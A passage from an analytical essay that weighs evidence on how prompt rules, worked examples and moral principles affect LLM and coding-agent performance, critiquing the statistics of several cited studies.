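The other main finding of *Guardrails Beat Guidance*, reflected in its title, is that the most helpful rules were prohibitions and the most harmful were positive directives. Zhang and colleagues removed the 18 curated rules one at a time and tested the agent on 35 tasks. Removing any of three rules lowered the score by more than 5 points, and all three were prohibitions. Without "do not refactor unrelated code", the agent solved seven fewer tasks, a drop of 20 points. The other two were about installing new dependencies and modifying unrelated files. Removing any of four other rules raised the score by more than 5 points, and all four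 were positive directives: read the existing tests, follow the code style, handle edge cases, and preserve compatibility.

Zhang and colleagues explain the pattern by saying that a capable agent can already program. In their account, a directive adds work that competes with the task, while a prohibition matters only when the agent is about to do something unhelpful. But if a single rule makes a 20-point difference, it is hard to argue that the content of the rules barely matters.

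The evidence for the pattern is weak. A clean split of three prohibitions and four directives has a 1 in 35 chance of arising at random (*p* = 0.029), but that result depends on the 5-point threshold, equivalent to two tasks. With a threshold of 7 points, *p* rises to 0.067, and with 10 points to 0.25. Two other prohibitions made no notable difference. In a separate test, the agent received one rule at a time on 17 tasks that it had been solving reliably. The rule against installing dependencies, one of the three helpful prohibitions, was among the worst, with four failures compared with the two or so expected by chance.

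Yang and Fan found a similar tendency in five cases where a skill had helped. Removing the skill's "don't" rules lowered performance by 3.1 points on average, while removing its positive rules did not lower it. But the interval for the 3.1-point drop runs from −3.3 to 9.8, which includes zero.

Some positive directives do work. In *Specification Before Generation*, Dhuri (2026) put a 267-word list of constraints in front of 50 programming tasks involving payments, dates or passwords. One constraint required any operation that a customer's software might retry to check an identifying key first, so that nobody pays twice. Across five models, cases where this check was missing fell from 32 to 2, and the total number of defects that Dhuri looked for fell from 148 to 23. A security scanner developed independently of the constraints found 11 problems instead of 53.

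Dhuri did not test neutral text of the same length or an instruction to reason first, and acknowledges that extra deliberation could explain part of the result. The main checks also measure compliance with the constraints, where specific content usually matters. Still, a general reminder to be careful seems unlikely to make five models add the same missing check. Dhuri's directive may differ from "follow the code style" because it named something the models often omitted. If so, a rule's usefulness depends mainly on whether it changes what models do by default, and less on whether it says "do" or "don't".

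The benchmark may also favour prohibitions. Bug fixes on SWE-bench are usually small, and an agent that rewrites unrelated code risks breaking a test. Zhang and colleagues note that such prohibitions might not help on tasks that need broader changes.

### Relevant examples with wrong answers

Random content can also work as well as relevant content because the relevant content is worse in some other way. In *Relevant or Random*, Qin, Xia and colleagues (2024) studied a method in which a model writes a few worked examples similar to the question, then answers it. They changed the prompt so that the model wrote other kinds of examples. The table shows GPT-3.5's accuracy in per cent.

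| Examples the model wrote for itself | School maths | Competition maths | Five logic and language tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant to the question | 71.5 | 33.3 | 63.2 |
| Random, same kind of problem | 75.1 | 36.3 | 60.4 |
| Random, other kinds of problem | 76.3 | 34.1 | 56.4 |
| Biology questions | 75.3 | 34.6 | 61.7 |

In mathematics, an account of photosynthesis helped more than a similar problem. But relevant examples did best on average on the logic and language tasks.

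The mathematics result seems to occur because problems similar to a hard question are also hard, and GPT-3.5 often solved its own examples wrongly. For competition maths, Qin and colleagues checked 50 examples of each type by hand and found correct solutions in 62 per cent of the relevant examples and 86 per cent of the random mathematical ones.

They then tried to separate the effects of relevance and correctness by putting the examples in a new prompt and replacing their answers with GPT-4's, which were mostly right. On competition maths, accuracy rose from 37.0 to 44.4 per cent with relevant examples, but only from 39.2 to 40.0 per cent with random ones. On school maths, accuracy was about 75 per cent with both types, within half a point of each other.

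Qin and colleagues conclude that the key factor is the accuracy of the examples, not their relevance. But in their figures, relevance seems to have helped on the harder problems once the examples were correct. They also did not test a prompt without examples, because earlier work had already compared relevant examples with a plain prompt, so we can't tell how much the random examples helped, if at all.

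Principles that a model writes for itself carry the same risk. For the question about the father's driving, a model might write, "Anyone with a dementia diagnosis must stop driving at once." That principle fits the question closely but may well be wrong for him, while a randomly drawn principle about admitting uncertainty is sound. A fair comparison would check that the principles in both arms are equally good, as well as which ones fit the question.

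### Two earlier results behind context priming

Zhang and colleagues trace context priming to two earlier papers, both about much weaker models. One of them, *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?* (Webson and Pavlick, 2021), tested models on deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Some prompts explained this task properly, some described a different task, and some put an irrelevant remark between the sentences, such as a warning not to boil bonito flakes for too long. Models learned just as quickly with the irrelevant remark as with the proper instruction, but they usually did far worse with no added text.

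In most of the tests, the models also saw 4 to 256 labelled examples of the task, so this may not be priming even though it looks like it. The examples showed the models what to do, which left little for the instruction to add. Without examples, most of the models did barely better than chance. The exception was a family trained to follow instructions, whose most broadly trained member, T0++, responded differently to proper, misleading and irrelevant prompts. Webson and Pavlick state that the lack of a significant difference doesn't prove there is none, and they rest their argument on how small the differences were.

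In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) gave 12 models labelled examples and replaced the correct labels with random ones. Accuracy fell by only 0 to 5 points. However, replacing the example texts with unrelated sentences lowered it by 3 to 16 points in most of the setups tested. The examples seem to have worked by showing the models the topic, the possible answers and the format, so the result doesn't suggest that a text on the wrong subject does as well as one on the right subject.

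Later work has narrowed both findings. Min and colleagues used tasks with a short list of possible answers, from which a model can guess the task. In the mathematics tests by Qin and colleagues, where the answer could be any number, correcting the examples raised accuracy by up to 7 points. Current models also follow written instructions closely, as the uv example and the compliance studies show, so the idea that models hardly use the meaning of their instructions is out of date. General advice may still add little for a model that already works that way.

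### From code to moral advice

The same statistical lessons apply to moral principles. When a judge model gives scores instead of passes and fails, the variance of the paired differences replaces *d* in the formula. If those differences have a standard deviation of 1 on a ten-point scale, a test with 30 posts, like the one for SPRI, can reliably detect a gap of about half a point.

General coding rules add little because capable models have already learned that they should do things like run the tests. Principles probably add little for the same reason, since these models have also learned that they should consider who could be harmed.

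The finding that random rules work as well as curated ones is much harder to apply to moral principles. A coding rule doesn't change what counts as a correct fix, because the project's tests stay the same, but a moral principle can change what counts as a good answer. A principle that puts safety first and one that puts the father's independence first may lead to opposite advice, so a level average score doesn't show that choosing between them at random is harmless.

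A coding agent also has ways to recover from bad advice. It can identify rules for building websites as irrelevant to the bug, and it can run the tests to check its fix. A model advising the family can't test its answer before giving it, and irrelevant text seems to misdirect open-ended answers, as the default principles did in the SPRI experiments. Random moral principles could therefore do more damage than random coding rules. But broad moral principles fit more questions by chance, which would narrow the gap.

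The preference for prohibitions in coding may not hold for advice, so it needs a new test there. "Do not refactor unrelated code" keeps a fix small, which is usually what a project needs. "Do not tell people what to do" might keep advice short in the same way, but it could also prevent the model from answering the family's question about whether to take away the keys.
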